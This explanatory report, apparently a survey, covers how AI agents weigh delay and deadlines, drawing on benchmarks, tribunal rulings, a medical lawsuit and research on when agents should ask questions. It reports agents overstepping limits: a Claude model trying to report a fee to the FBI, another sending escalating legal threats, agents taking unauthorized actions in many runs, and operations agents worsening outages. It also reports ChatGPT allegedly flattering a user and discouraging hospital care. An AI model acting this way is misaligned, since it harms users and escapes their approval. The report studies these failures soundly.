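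Agents often assumed the goods had arrived as soon as the delivery date came. They tried to restock the machine in the morning, found nothing and concluded something had gone wrong, when they only needed to check again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had failed, declared it closed, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked once, before its order arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

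These agents treated an estimate as certain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, although its results varied widely between runs. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not make the same mistake.

Backlund and Petersson also changed the daily fee in runs with GPT-4o mini. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. With no fee, sales didn't rise, and the agent often just waited for the next day. They suggest that the fee had put pressure on the agent to work. The agent still lost potential sales by waiting, so it may have responded to a visible fee while ignoring a larger loss that didn't appear as a charge. This is uncertain, because each setting had only five runs and the results varied a lot.

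More recent agents also struggle to run such businesses. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse, orders ahead to allow for delivery times, and pays for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control program. The agent also sets prices and chooses products, so this result alone doesn't show that timing was the problem.

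### Accepting work with due dates

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a simulated start-up to run for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent chooses jobs from a marketplace, and the time allowed for each job starts when the agent accepts it. If the company finishes late, it receives no payment, loses reputation and pays a penalty equal to 35% of the advertised reward. The agent's instructions mention the lost payment and reputation but not the penalty, so they understate the cost of being late.

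After the agent accepted a job, some clients secretly increased the work to at least three times the stated amount, which made the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing those deadlines is better evidence of how well an agent chooses clients than of how well it judges time. But seven models also missed a substantial share of their deadlines because they assigned unsuitable employees or spread employees across too many jobs. They could have predicted these delays, since they could look up the amount of work and each employee's speed.

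In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake even after writing a correct formula for checking whether the staff could finish a job in time and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without inspecting them. It averaged about seven active jobs over the run, and 41% of its 17 failed jobs would have succeeded with all eight employees assigned to them. Across three runs, Sonnet finished with an average of $103,000 and went bankrupt twice. Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly followed a one-job-at-a-time rule, averaged $1.27 million and never went bankrupt.

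The instructions partly encouraged Sonnet's behaviour by telling agents to run several jobs at once when possible. They also stated that employees on two jobs work at half speed on each. Suppose two jobs each need the whole team for six days and are due eight days after acceptance. An agent that accepts both today and divides the team will finish both on day 12, four days late. If it accepts the second job only after finishing the first, it will meet both deadlines, provided the second job is still available.

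In YC-Bench, the simulated clock moves only when the agent advances it, so long reasoning doesn't delay any work. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents plan around deadlines, but not whether they think quickly enough to meet them.

### Using the time while something cooks

An agent can also save time by doing other work during a wait. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated kitchen. Every step takes effect immediately in the synchronous tasks, but some steps take time in the asynchronous ones, so an efficient cook puts the burger on the stove and cuts the lettuce while the burger cooks. Each set has ten recipes with ten kitchen layouts, and an agent fails if it uses more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

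GPT-4o, the best of the four models from 2024, completed 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones. Its success rate on the asynchronous tasks was 16% when it started the slow steps first and 6% when it didn't.

Most of the gap, however, probably comes from something other than misjudging time. In 53% of GPT-4o's asynchronous failures, the main error was breaking the rule that allows only one item at a station. The asynchronous recipes also use more stations, such as stoves, fryers and sinks, and usually need more steps, so they would be harder even if nothing took time to cook.

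In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 and a looser limit on steps. The table includes GPT-4o's original results for comparison.

| Model | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 60% |

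The newer models did better but still had a gap of 32 to 43 percentage points. Li, Yan and Mortazavi then gave the models an organised record of the kitchen, a warning when they repeated themselves, and a preview of each possible action's effects. Qwen3's asynchronous score rose from 31% to 72%, and its gap halved. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to have come from losing track of the kitchen, although the preview may also have helped it use waiting time.

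### Harm from acting too soon

An operations agent that reacts to every alert could make an outage worse. SRE-Marathon offers some evidence, because Tian and colleagues compared the harm to users with and without an agent intervening. One agent, RAG, makes one plan per turn and carries it out as written. When it used Kimi K2.5, users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent, and 47% of its 68 actions did not target any service with an active fault.

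The measure is too noisy to show that haste caused this harm. With the same model, Keep-agent took 69 actions and misdirected about as many, but users had 8% fewer failed or slow requests than with no agent. With OpsMem, which took only five actions in three runs, users had 24% more. With ORBIT they had 7% fewer, which cannot be an effect of repairs because ORBIT took no actions.

Evidence from real deployments is even thinner. Clark and colleagues report that the makers of two commercial products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, have tested them on SREGym, but benchmark scores don't show what happens in customers' systems. None of these studies documents a real outage that an operations agent caused by acting too soon. Clark and colleagues mention outages at major services caused by AI-generated code, but those involve mistakes in writing software, which may have nothing to do with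 a hurried response to an incident.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents with vague instructions took unauthorized actions in 56% to 68% of runs. This is a reason to be cautious about giving agents control of live systems, but it doesn't show that time pressure caused the unauthorized actions.

A test for agents that act too hastily also has to detect agents that are too cautious. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes 100 replayed incidents, half of which lack some of the evidence needed for a diagnosis, so an agent that always acts or always holds back would not do well.

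*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends giving agents more authority only after tests at the same level of authority show that they restore service with acceptable side effects. Until then, a person has to approve the riskier actions, which takes time. If a failing checkout costs £600 an hour, waiting half an hour for an engineer costs £300. The wait is worthwhile if it prevents a 10% chance of £5,000 in damage, but not if the action is a rollback that the agent could reverse within minutes at little cost.

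## Court records and complaints about missed windows

Unlike simulations, court and tribunal decisions record actual losses, and a few describe what a chatbot told the person involved. In most of the known legal cases, the deadline had already passed when the person used the chatbot, so the chatbot could not have caused them to miss it.

### Claims that were already too late

Branden Deysel resigned from the company Electra Lift on 19 October 2022. In 2025 he used ChatGPT to prepare a claim that the company had in effect dismissed him unlawfully. The law allows 21 days for such a claim. *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), a decision by Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, gives the delay as 919 days. That figure probably runs from the resignation, because *Use of AI criticised by FWC*, by the employment lawyer Byrnes (2025), puts the filing almost 900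 days after the deadline.

Deysel's 21 days ran out in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th, so ChatGPT did not cause him to miss the window. He blamed the delay on not knowing his rights and on fear of retaliation.

When Deysel did use ChatGPT, it told him that the company had broken several laws and suggested various legal actions, including this one. It also advised him to see a lawyer or union representative, which he didn't do. Deputy President Tony Slevin saw no basis for the suggested claims and called the case hopeless. He also counted Deysel's reliance on ChatGPT as a reason not to extend the time limit. Byrnes thinks ChatGPT may have led or encouraged Deysel to bring the claim.

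Slevin does not record whether ChatGPT mentioned the time limit, so Deysel may have filed despite a warning. If ChatGPT didn't mention the limit, it left out the most important fact about the claim. By asking when the job ended, it could have told Deysel that he was more than two years late and needed to show exceptional circumstances.

In *Berman v. Matteucci*, an American prisoner without a lawyer asked a federal court to review his detention. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the judge's opinion in *Another Example of a Pro Se Litigant Trying to Use ChatGPT (Unsuccessfully)*. Berman had one year to file from the date his conviction became final. The opinion gives that date as both January and December 2011, so the deadline passed in 2012 at the latest. Berman argued that the year should start in April 2023, when a chatbot helped him find a constitutional argument against his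 sentence.

The one-year limit can start later, when a prisoner discovers new facts. But Judge Michael Mosman held that a new legal argument about known facts doesn't count, and he dismissed the petition. The limit had expired more than ten years before the chatbot arrived, so the chatbot didn't cause the delay. The opinion doesn't record whether the chatbot warned Berman about the limit. An agent that offers a user a new legal theory should also check whether the user still has time to use it, because the user may mistake an old claim for a new one.

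In two other cases, AI also played a role only after the deadline. The Ontario Bar Association's *Ensuring Accuracy in the Age of AI* describes a worker in British Columbia who lost his job in July 2023 and complained in September 2024, after the time limit had passed. The article examines the use of AI in his later submissions asking for an extension. Pulse Tasmania's *Supreme Court warns on AI after man cites 'hallucinated' case* reports that a man challenged orders to pay legal costs about five years after magistrates made them, and cited a case that AI had invented.

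### A wrong address on the day before the deadline

The safety regulator in New South Wales issued notices seizing A$80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks, a company in a rural part of the state. The company asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission for a review. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an incident register entry that quotes ABC News, the company emailed its application on 3 December, a day before the deadline. The year was presumably 2025, because ABC reported the ruling on 2 December 2026. The address ChatGPT had supplied did not exist, and the company received no notice that delivery had failed.

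Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. The company lost its chance to save the fireworks and avoid a bill of more than $100,000 for destroying them. Arndt called the case "a fairly straightforward demonstration" of the risk of relying on a chatbot without enough checking.

This is the clearest known case of a chatbot's error causing someone to miss a legal deadline. With the right address, the application would apparently have arrived in time. But the company also left itself only a day to catch a mistake. The register contains no sign that ChatGPT got the deadline wrong or advised waiting.

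An agent that accounted for delay would still have immediately recommended checking the address on the tribunal's website and phoning to confirm that the email had arrived, because only one day was left. Each check takes a minute. If the company had an even chance of winning the review, which would have saved it about $180,000, a 1% risk of a wrong address would cost it $900 on average. With three weeks left, the company might have noticed the lack of a reply and sent the application again.

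Tribunals can enforce deadlines to the second. In the Fair Work Commission's *Khan Tim So v Greek Orthodox Community Of St George Brisbane* (2026), a worker's online application arrived four seconds after his 21-day filing period ended at midnight. He argued that he had finished every step in time and that the system was slow to process the application. Under the tribunal's rules, an application counts as made when the system receives it, regardless of when the applicant clicks "submit". Deputy President Lake accepted that the claim had some merit and that the delay had not harmed the employer, but dismissed it because the worker had no good reason for leaving it so late. He cited an earlier refusal of a claim that was three seconds late.

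The decision doesn't mention AI, but an agent that finished slightly late, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AgentTime, would lose such a claim.

The reason for a delay can matter more than its length. The same tribunal accepted a claim that was a whole day late because of a lawyer's error, according to Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Edlar Pty Ltd* (2026). It accepted another late claim after a union withdrew from the worker's case two days before the deadline, according to HRD's *Fair Work lets worker's late dismissal case proceed after union walkout* (2026). Inland Fireworks applied to a different tribunal under state law, so these cases don't show that tribunals forgive lawyers' mistakes but not chatbots'. Still, a user can't assume that a chatbot's mistake will get them extra time.

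### Advice to wait for more symptoms

Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for blood clots that nearly killed him. The account below comes from the complaint his lawyers wrote, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026).

Winters became dizzy at home on 4 June 2025, and four days later he had to stop in the middle of a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of his time in a recliner. ChatGPT told him he had a disorder of the nervous system and that resting there was the right treatment. When he told it people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Later it suggested that his condition would be serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes.

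In July Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was probably "not something dangerous". Hours later, on the 13th, he called an ambulance. Hospital scans showed large clots in both lungs (a pulmonary embolism). His doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement and thought smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms. Winters says he lost his career and home as a result.

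OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. He also said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies the problem (Reuters, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, 2026).

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT encouraged the immobility that may have caused Winters's clots and discouraged Winters from going to hospital, where doctors could have found them. The delay could have been as long as five weeks if the first dizzy spells came from small clots, or only hours if the groin pain was the first sign.

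It is harder to establish what Winters would have done without ChatGPT. He might have stayed at home anyway, because the emergency crew had already reassured him and earlier doctors had dismissed his symptoms. Members of his church and his wife, a registered nurse, could instead have persuaded him to seek care. The conversations are better evidence of the advice he received than most people have, because a court can read exactly what he asked and when, but the complaint quotes only selected messages.

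The advice to wait for eight to ten more episodes is bad even if we don't know the diagnosis. He could have learned more by waiting only if he had further episodes, each of which might have been dangerous, while a hospital could have examined him the same day.

Winters used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, so the case is weak evidence about current models. More recent tests of triage advice are better evidence.

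### No known ruling on a wrong time limit

There appears to be no published ruling in which someone asked for more time because a chatbot had told them the wrong time limit. Models make this mistake in written tests, so it has probably happened to real users too. The lack of rulings may be partly because blaming a chatbot seldom helps. In Deysel's case, the Fair Work Commission repeated its long-standing position that not knowing the time limit is no excuse for missing it.

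In *Mr W Murray v Network Rail Infrastructure Ltd*, a British Employment Tribunal case that did not involve AI, a worker counted his three-month time limit from the date of his Acas certificate instead of the end of his job. The judge pointed out that an internet search would have shown him the mistake. A judge who takes that view would probably also expect a chatbot user to check the chatbot's answer against an official page.

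People also miss deadlines by trying to get a claim exactly right. In the Employment Tribunal case *Edward Anderson v Delta Slaley Hall Co Limited*, the claimant said he filed late because he was waiting for an adviser at Citizens Advice, a British charity, to make sure his claim was correct. An agent could make a user miss a deadline in the same way by offering to improve a draft once more.

### How often lawyers miss deadlines

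Judging chatbots fairly also requires comparing them with human advisers. The usual source is the American Bar Association (ABA), which collects data from insurers on clients' malpractice claims against lawyers. The *2024 LMICK Annual Claims Report*, from the insurer Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky, reproduces the ABA's 2019 study results next to the insurer's own. The table shows deadline errors as a percentage of all claims.

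| Alleged error | ABA, 2019 | Kentucky, 2021 | Kentucky, 2022 | Kentucky, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know or work out the deadline | 6.57% | 2.38% | 5.00% | 6.36% |
| Did not put it in the calendar properly | 7.40% | 5.95% | 2.50% | 14.55% |
| Did not act on the calendar | 2.54% | 1.19% | 1.67% | 3.64% |
| All deadline errors | 16.51% | 9.52% | 9.17% | 24.55% |

About 60% of the deadline errors in the national figures were failures to record a date or act on it, rather than failures to find out what it was. Software can prevent many of these errors by sending reminders, but a chatbot that mentions the right date only once does not prevent them.

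The Kentucky percentages vary so much because they come from few cases. The rise from 9% to 25% is an increase from about 11 cases to 27.

Some articles give much higher shares. LawToolBox (2025), which sells deadline software, cites almost 40% from a 1995 ABA survey and just over 30% from a later one. The errors it lists for the later figure include procrastination and choosing the wrong procedure, which don't always involve a missed deadline. The one-third figure in NWSidebar's *Risk Management by the Numbers* (2020) covers all administrative errors and problems with clients, not just calendar mistakes.

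A newer ABA study covers 2020 to 2023. According to Swiss Re Corporate Solutions' *ABA Profile of Legal Malpractice Claims Study 2020-2023* (2024), failures to start proceedings on time became more common, even though most firms now have computerised calendars. Bassingthwaighte's *How to Manage the Risks Associated with Substantive Malpractice Missteps* reports that 51% of claims involved substantive errors, which include not knowing a deadline along with many other mistakes. Neither article gives a new total for deadline errors.

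These percentages describe accusations, many of which fail. In the Missouri Department of Commerce & Insurance's *2020 Missouri Legal Malpractice Insurance Report* (2021), only 28% of the 1,798 claims that insurers closed during a ten-year period ended in a payment.

Court records and complaints also don't show how often lawyers miss deadlines. Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky reports 2.32 claims per 100 insured lawyers in 2023. If a quarter of those involved deadlines, about one lawyer in 170 faced such a claim that year. Most lawyers handle many deadlines a year, so the rate of claims per deadline must be far lower. But claims undercount missed deadlines, because some clients never notice the mistake or decide not to sue. There are no comparable figures for chatbots, so we can't yet tell whether they cause people to miss more deadlines than lawyers do.

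### Faster filing and more claims

Chatbots can also help people file in time. Justice Adam Hatcher, the Fair Work Commission's president, tried ChatGPT and found that it could prepare an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes. In a speech covered by iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he said that a dismissed worker can learn from a chatbot within minutes that the tribunal exists and that they have 21 days to apply. He called this a win for access to justice. A worker who first learns of the limit on the last day could still prepare a claim that evening.

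Hatcher also found that ChatGPT invented some of the facts in his test application. Real users have had mixed results. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* reports one success, while Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) describes a worker whose hopeless case became expensive after faulty AI advice.

Hatcher expected the tribunal's workload to be more than 70% higher than three years earlier, and he said AI was the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. He based this partly on the AI-generated language in many applications. That language shows that people use AI to write claims, but not how many would have filed without it. The total also doesn't show how many of the extra claims arrived on time, or how many were as late as Deysel's.

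The extra claims delay other people's cases. The tribunal has begun to miss its target for the share of decisions it makes within 12 weeks, and Hatcher expects further delays. An agent that tells every user to file can keep that user from missing the window but delay people with stronger claims, just as sending every patient to the emergency department can delay sicker patients.

### What case reports leave out

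A case report can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, but not how common it is. Suppose one in 100 people who lose a claim through a chatbot's mistake asks for more time and tells the tribunal why. One ruling like the one on Inland Fireworks would then represent about 100 lost claims. That would be a failure rate of 1% if 10,000 people had asked a chatbot for help with a deadline, but 0.01% if a million had.

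These records don't identify people whom a chatbot warned in time. A worker who learns about the 21-day limit from ChatGPT on Monday and files on Wednesday looks like any other claimant who filed on time. Missing these cases makes chatbots look more harmful than they are. The records also miss people who follow bad advice, discover that they are too late and give up without filing, which makes chatbots look less harmful than they are.

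The same problem applies to the lawsuit over the embolism. Reuters cites a January 2026 OpenAI report that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If ChatGPT wrongly told one in a million of them to wait, 40 people a day would get that advice. One lawsuit is consistent with that rate and with a much higher or lower one.

Tribunals could collect better data. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people to disclose whether they used generative AI to prepare a document, according to Dynamic Business. It could now compare how often applications with and without AI arrive late. Any difference might not be due to AI, because people who use it may be less likely to have a lawyer, and some, like Deysel, turn to it only after the deadline. The rule also covers only AI used to prepare documents. If a worker applied late because a chatbot had advised waiting for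 an internal appeal, but wrote the application alone, the form would not mention that advice.

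## How an agent can learn what delay costs the user

Branden Deysel filed his Australian dismissal claim more than two years late and said he hadn't known his rights. If ChatGPT had asked him whether he faced a deadline, he would probably have said no. But he knew when his job had ended, so an agent that asked for that date could have applied the 21-day filing limit.

Users know some costs of delay better than an agent could. A manager knows whether getting a report on Thursday instead of Wednesday is a nuisance or means the board will decide without it, so an agent can learn this by asking. But the manager may not know that a limitation period, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, is running on a dispute with a supplier. To identify that deadline, the agent needs to know the relevant law and ask for the facts that determine it.

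### Asking directly and offering a choice

The simplest method is to ask the user when they need the result and what happens if it is late. This fails when people answer "as soon as possible" for every task, since they lose nothing by asking for speed. Even a careful user may find it hard to say how much an hour's delay matters.

An agent can learn what delay costs the user by offering a choice between a faster result and a better one. For example, it might offer a rough comparison of suppliers in ten minutes or a checked one tomorrow morning. Suppose the user expects the checked version to save them an extra £50. If they choose the rough one, waiting until morning would cost them at least £50. If they choose to wait, the delay costs them less than that.

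Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, describe a more detailed version, in which people say how much they would pay to avoid increasingly long delays. If a user would pay £5 to avoid a one-hour delay, £10 to avoid two hours and £200 to avoid three, something important probably happens between the second hour and the third.

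A user's choice between options is misleading if the agent describes the options wrongly. In AgentTime, agents' forecasts of their own running time were typically off by a factor of nearly three, so an option described as taking ten minutes might take four or thirty. Users also can't judge how much a loss matters if they have never heard of it.

### Three questions and the curve they give

Suppose a user has two tickets for a concert at 7pm on Saturday and can't go. At 7pm on Monday, they ask an agent to find the best place to sell them. The agent replies with three questions in one message.

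The agent asks what happens if the user still has the tickets on Saturday evening, and the user says they will be worthless once the concert starts. It then asks how fast the price is falling. The user says similar pairs sell for £200 today and the price has been dropping by about £20 a day. These two answers give a delay-cost curve. Finally, the agent asks whether the user can undo a listing, and the user says they can until somebody buys the tickets.

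| Time of sale | Price | Cost of waiting since Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7pm | £200 | £0 |
| Tuesday, 7pm | £180 | £20 |
| Wednesday, 7pm | £160 | £40 |
| Thursday, 7pm | £140 | £60 |
| Friday, 7pm | £120 | £80 |
| Saturday, just before 7pm | £100 | £100 |
| Saturday, after 7pm | £0 | £200 |

The curve combines a decaying option with a hard deadline. Under the stopping rule, spending a day comparing websites is worthwhile only if it raises Tuesday's price by more than £20, or about 11%. The user's estimate of £20 a day may be wrong, but the agent needs a better one only if a plausible error would change the decision.

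Comparing sites first wouldn't be worth the delay here, because the user can list the tickets tonight and withdraw the listing if the agent finds a better site tomorrow. If the first site required an exclusive listing until Saturday, it might be.

The same questions would not work for the dismissed London worker. If the agent asked what happens if they do nothing by Friday, the worker would probably say "nothing", because the internal appeal is still going on. The agent would then assume that delay costs nothing, when the value of the claim is about to fall from £6,000 to £300. In a legal dispute, the agent should instead ask what happened and when, and then work out for itself what delay would cost.

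### Inferring urgency from messages

An agent can also estimate the cost of delay from what people write and do, without asking them. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013, first published in 1999) used this approach to decide when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email.

Their system estimated the probability that each message was time-critical. It looked at who had sent the message, whether it mentioned future dates, and whether it contained phrases such as "as soon as possible". Each class of message had its own rate of loss, so the system could calculate

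expected loss per hour = Σ p(class) × loss per hour for that class.

The expected cost of delayed review is the cost per unit of time multiplied by the expected time until the user would check their email anyway. The system also estimated the cost of an interruption from evidence such as the user's calendar, their typing and the sound of conversation in the room. It should send an alert when the expected cost of delayed review is higher than the cost of interrupting the user.

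Suppose a message has a 20% chance of being time-critical, in which case each hour of delay costs the user £30, and an 80% chance of being routine, in which case each hour costs 50p. The expected cost of delay is £6 + £0.40 = £6.40 an hour. The user will probably check their email in about an hour, so an immediate alert is worth about £6.40.

The user has a 60% chance of being deep in writing, when an interruption costs £8, and a 40% chance of browsing, when it costs £1. The expected cost of interrupting is therefore £4.80 + £0.40 = £5.20. Sending the alert now is worth £6.40, so the system should send it, for a net gain of £1.20. If the evidence raised the probability of writing to 90%, the expected cost would rise to £7.30, and the alert should wait. An agent with a question for its user could do the same calculation, comparing the expected cost of interrupting with what it would lose by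 getting the answer later.

In one test, a member of the research team who had helped to build the system rated the urgency of 200 emails, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's estimates. That is a close match, but for only one person. The ratings also reflected that person's own sense of urgency, so the test couldn't show whether the system would catch a deadline its user had missed. For example, an email that says "Please find attached the decision on your application" contains no urgent phrase, but it may start a limitation period.

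People's behaviour and their preferences about when an assistant should recheck old information have the same weakness as evidence, because both reflect what people believe about the cost of delay. Someone who marks every message as urgent will lead the agent to overestimate that cost, and someone who calmly waits for an appeal while a claim expires will lead it to underestimate it.

### Rules for the field, and a default when nothing is known

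An agent can use rules such as limitation periods and medical triage guidelines to learn about costs the user doesn't know about. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), the source of the earlier example about the Department of Veterans Affairs, shows how this should work when facts are missing. A legal claim has "legal warrant" in their sense if it rests on a source that is current, applies to the user's situation and supports the claim.

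In their example, a tenant writes that the landlord won't repair the heating and asks how many days they have to file a claim. It would be unsound for the agent to reply that tenants generally have 30 days, because no single limit applies everywhere. Replying that it can't give legal advice would avoid a false deadline but wouldn't help the tenant. In the sound reply, the agent says that deadlines depend on the place, the lease, the date of notice and the court or tribunal. It offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice before stating any deadline.

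Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all three replies themselves to demonstrate a scoring method, so the example doesn't show how often real models give each kind. The method gives a response to a high-risk question no credit for its choice of approach if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law, and limited credit if it refuses to answer at all when it could have given a narrower answer.

The sound reply also limits delay, because the tenant can request the repair while the agent waits for the missing facts. An agent that weighed delay would put the advice to request the repair first, since the tenant is worse off for every day without heating. It could also warn, without naming a date, that some time limits are short.

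Rules fail when the agent applies the wrong one, such as applying the UK's old three-month tribunal limit to a dismissal in November 2026. Many tasks have no rule to look up, so the agent needs a default that depends on the field. In an employment dispute, it should assume that a limitation period is running until the dates show otherwise. When a user asks which novel to read next, it should assume that delay does no harm.

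Suppose 2% of people who ask about such disputes have a £5,000 claim that they will lose within a week unless the agent asks about dates. Asking is then worth up to £100 per person on average, and answering takes a few seconds. A default will still be wrong for unusual users, and if the agent treats everything as urgent by default, people may learn to ignore its warnings.

### When agents ask for clarification

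Several studies suggest that language models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises one benchmark in which ten models tended to do this, especially later in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details for their tools instead of asking. An agent that made up a dismissal date could calculate a precise deadline from it, and the user would have no reason to doubt the result.

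The timing of a question matters too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary detail from each task's instructions and gave it to the agent after a set percentage of the number of actions that an agent with full instructions typically took. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on one of their benchmarks, which tests tool use.

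| When the agent received the detail | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

When the agent didn't know the goal, such as which report the user wanted, an early answer restored nearly all of the lost performance, but an answer after 70% of the work was useless. Gulati and colleagues say that information about the input, such as which data source to use, keeps its value until about halfway. Their figures support this only weakly, because an answer after 30% of the work raised the success rate only three points above that with no answer. An agent should therefore ask about both the goal and the input near the start.

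They also gave three models from 2025 incomplete instructions, in 100 sessions per model, and let them decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 was 43% of the way through the task when it asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50% of the way through. In these tasks, a late answer hurt because the agent had already done work based on a wrong assumption. The experiment didn't include time windows that closed while the agent waited.

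*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for deciding whether to ask the user a question. A model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates possible answers to a question, and calculates how much those answers would improve its decision. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of the question. Across four kinds of task with different question costs, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons.

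Their cost term represents the user's time and effort, and it is the same for every question. To account for delay, an agent would also have to include what the user loses while it waits for an answer. Suppose a question would improve a decision by £30 on average and take £1 worth of the user's effort, while each hour of waiting makes the option worth £10 less. If the user replies in two hours, the question costs £21 in total and is worth asking. If they take four hours, it costs £41, so the agent should act on what it already knows.

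### Questions to an absent user

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include this wait in a mathematical model. An agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or get from a person who is available only some of the time. If the person has probability a of being available in each period, the expected wait is 1/a periods. Each period of delay costs w, answering takes effort worth η, and each search costs c. An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching after it has sent its question as long as

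q × (η + w/a) > c,

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds.

For example, suppose delay costs £10 an hour and the user has a one-in-four chance of being available in any hour. The expected wait is four hours, which costs £40. If answering takes £2 worth of the user's effort and each search costs £1, the agent should keep searching until the next search's chance of success falls below about 2.4% (£1 ÷ £42). If it finds the answer, it can withdraw the question.

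Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. This result fits the advice to ask early, but assumes that the delay cost is steady and that the agent already knows it. When there is a deadline, the agent needs to know more than the average wait. If the user in the example has a deadline in four hours, there is a 32% chance that they won't be available at any point before then.

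Several agents may also ask the same person questions, so answering one can delay the answers to others. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a method that took this into account reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

When the user is nearby but busy, a short wait usually does little harm. Achloptas and Horvitz studied 113 colleagues and found that their busy periods lasted an average of 43 seconds. They propose waiting for a free moment and interrupting if none comes within a time limit. In the simplest case, the loss from delay grows steadily and the user is equally likely to become free at any moment. The agent should then interrupt at once if the loss per minute of delay is greater than the loss from interrupting divided by the average wait in minutes.

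If an interruption costs £5 and the average wait is 43 seconds, interrupting is worthwhile when delay costs more than about £7 a minute. But those colleagues were active at their computers between 10am and 4pm. If waking a user at midnight costs £50 and they would otherwise be free in eight hours, the threshold is only £6.25 an hour. A leak that does £200 of damage an hour easily justifies a phone call, because the user wouldn't see a chat message until morning and the damage would continue all night.

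### A reversible step while the agent waits

Sometimes the agent can keep an option open until the user replies. Suppose a user asks an agent to research hotels for a conference and then goes to bed. At midnight the agent finds one room left at the best hotel, with free cancellation until the following evening. The next-best room costs £90 more. If there is an 80% chance that the user would want the room and a 50% chance that it will be gone by morning, waiting costs £36 on average. Booking the room now and cancelling it if the user doesn't want it would cost almost nothing.

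The objection is that the user asked for research, not a booking, and an expected gain of £36 doesn't give the agent permission to use their card. The agent may also be wrong about what it can undo. The hotel might reserve £180 on the card and leave too little for the user's rent. A tenant can withdraw a complaint that an agent sent in their name, but the landlord will still have read it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that acting too early on vague instructions may cause irreversible mistakes. If urgency alone allowed an agent to spend money, a website could also manipulate it into buying things by displaying "only one room left", whether or not it is true.

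Developers' published guidance leaves room both for asking the user first and for proceeding on assumptions. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, which favours asking. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, told them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. But OpenAI has also said it expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

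OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Intent and oversight can conflict in the hotel example, because booking the room probably serves the user's intent but removes their chance to approve the purchase.

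An agent can avoid most of this conflict by asking for permission before the user leaves. For example, it could ask whether it may book a room for up to £200, with free cancellation, if a good one seems likely to go overnight. The user can answer in seconds while still present, and the answer sets a limit that no website can change. If the agent didn't ask and can't reach the user, it should keep to the work it was given. It can prepare the booking for the user to confirm with one tap, and send a message that begins with the risk of losing the room.

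## Training agents to weigh delay

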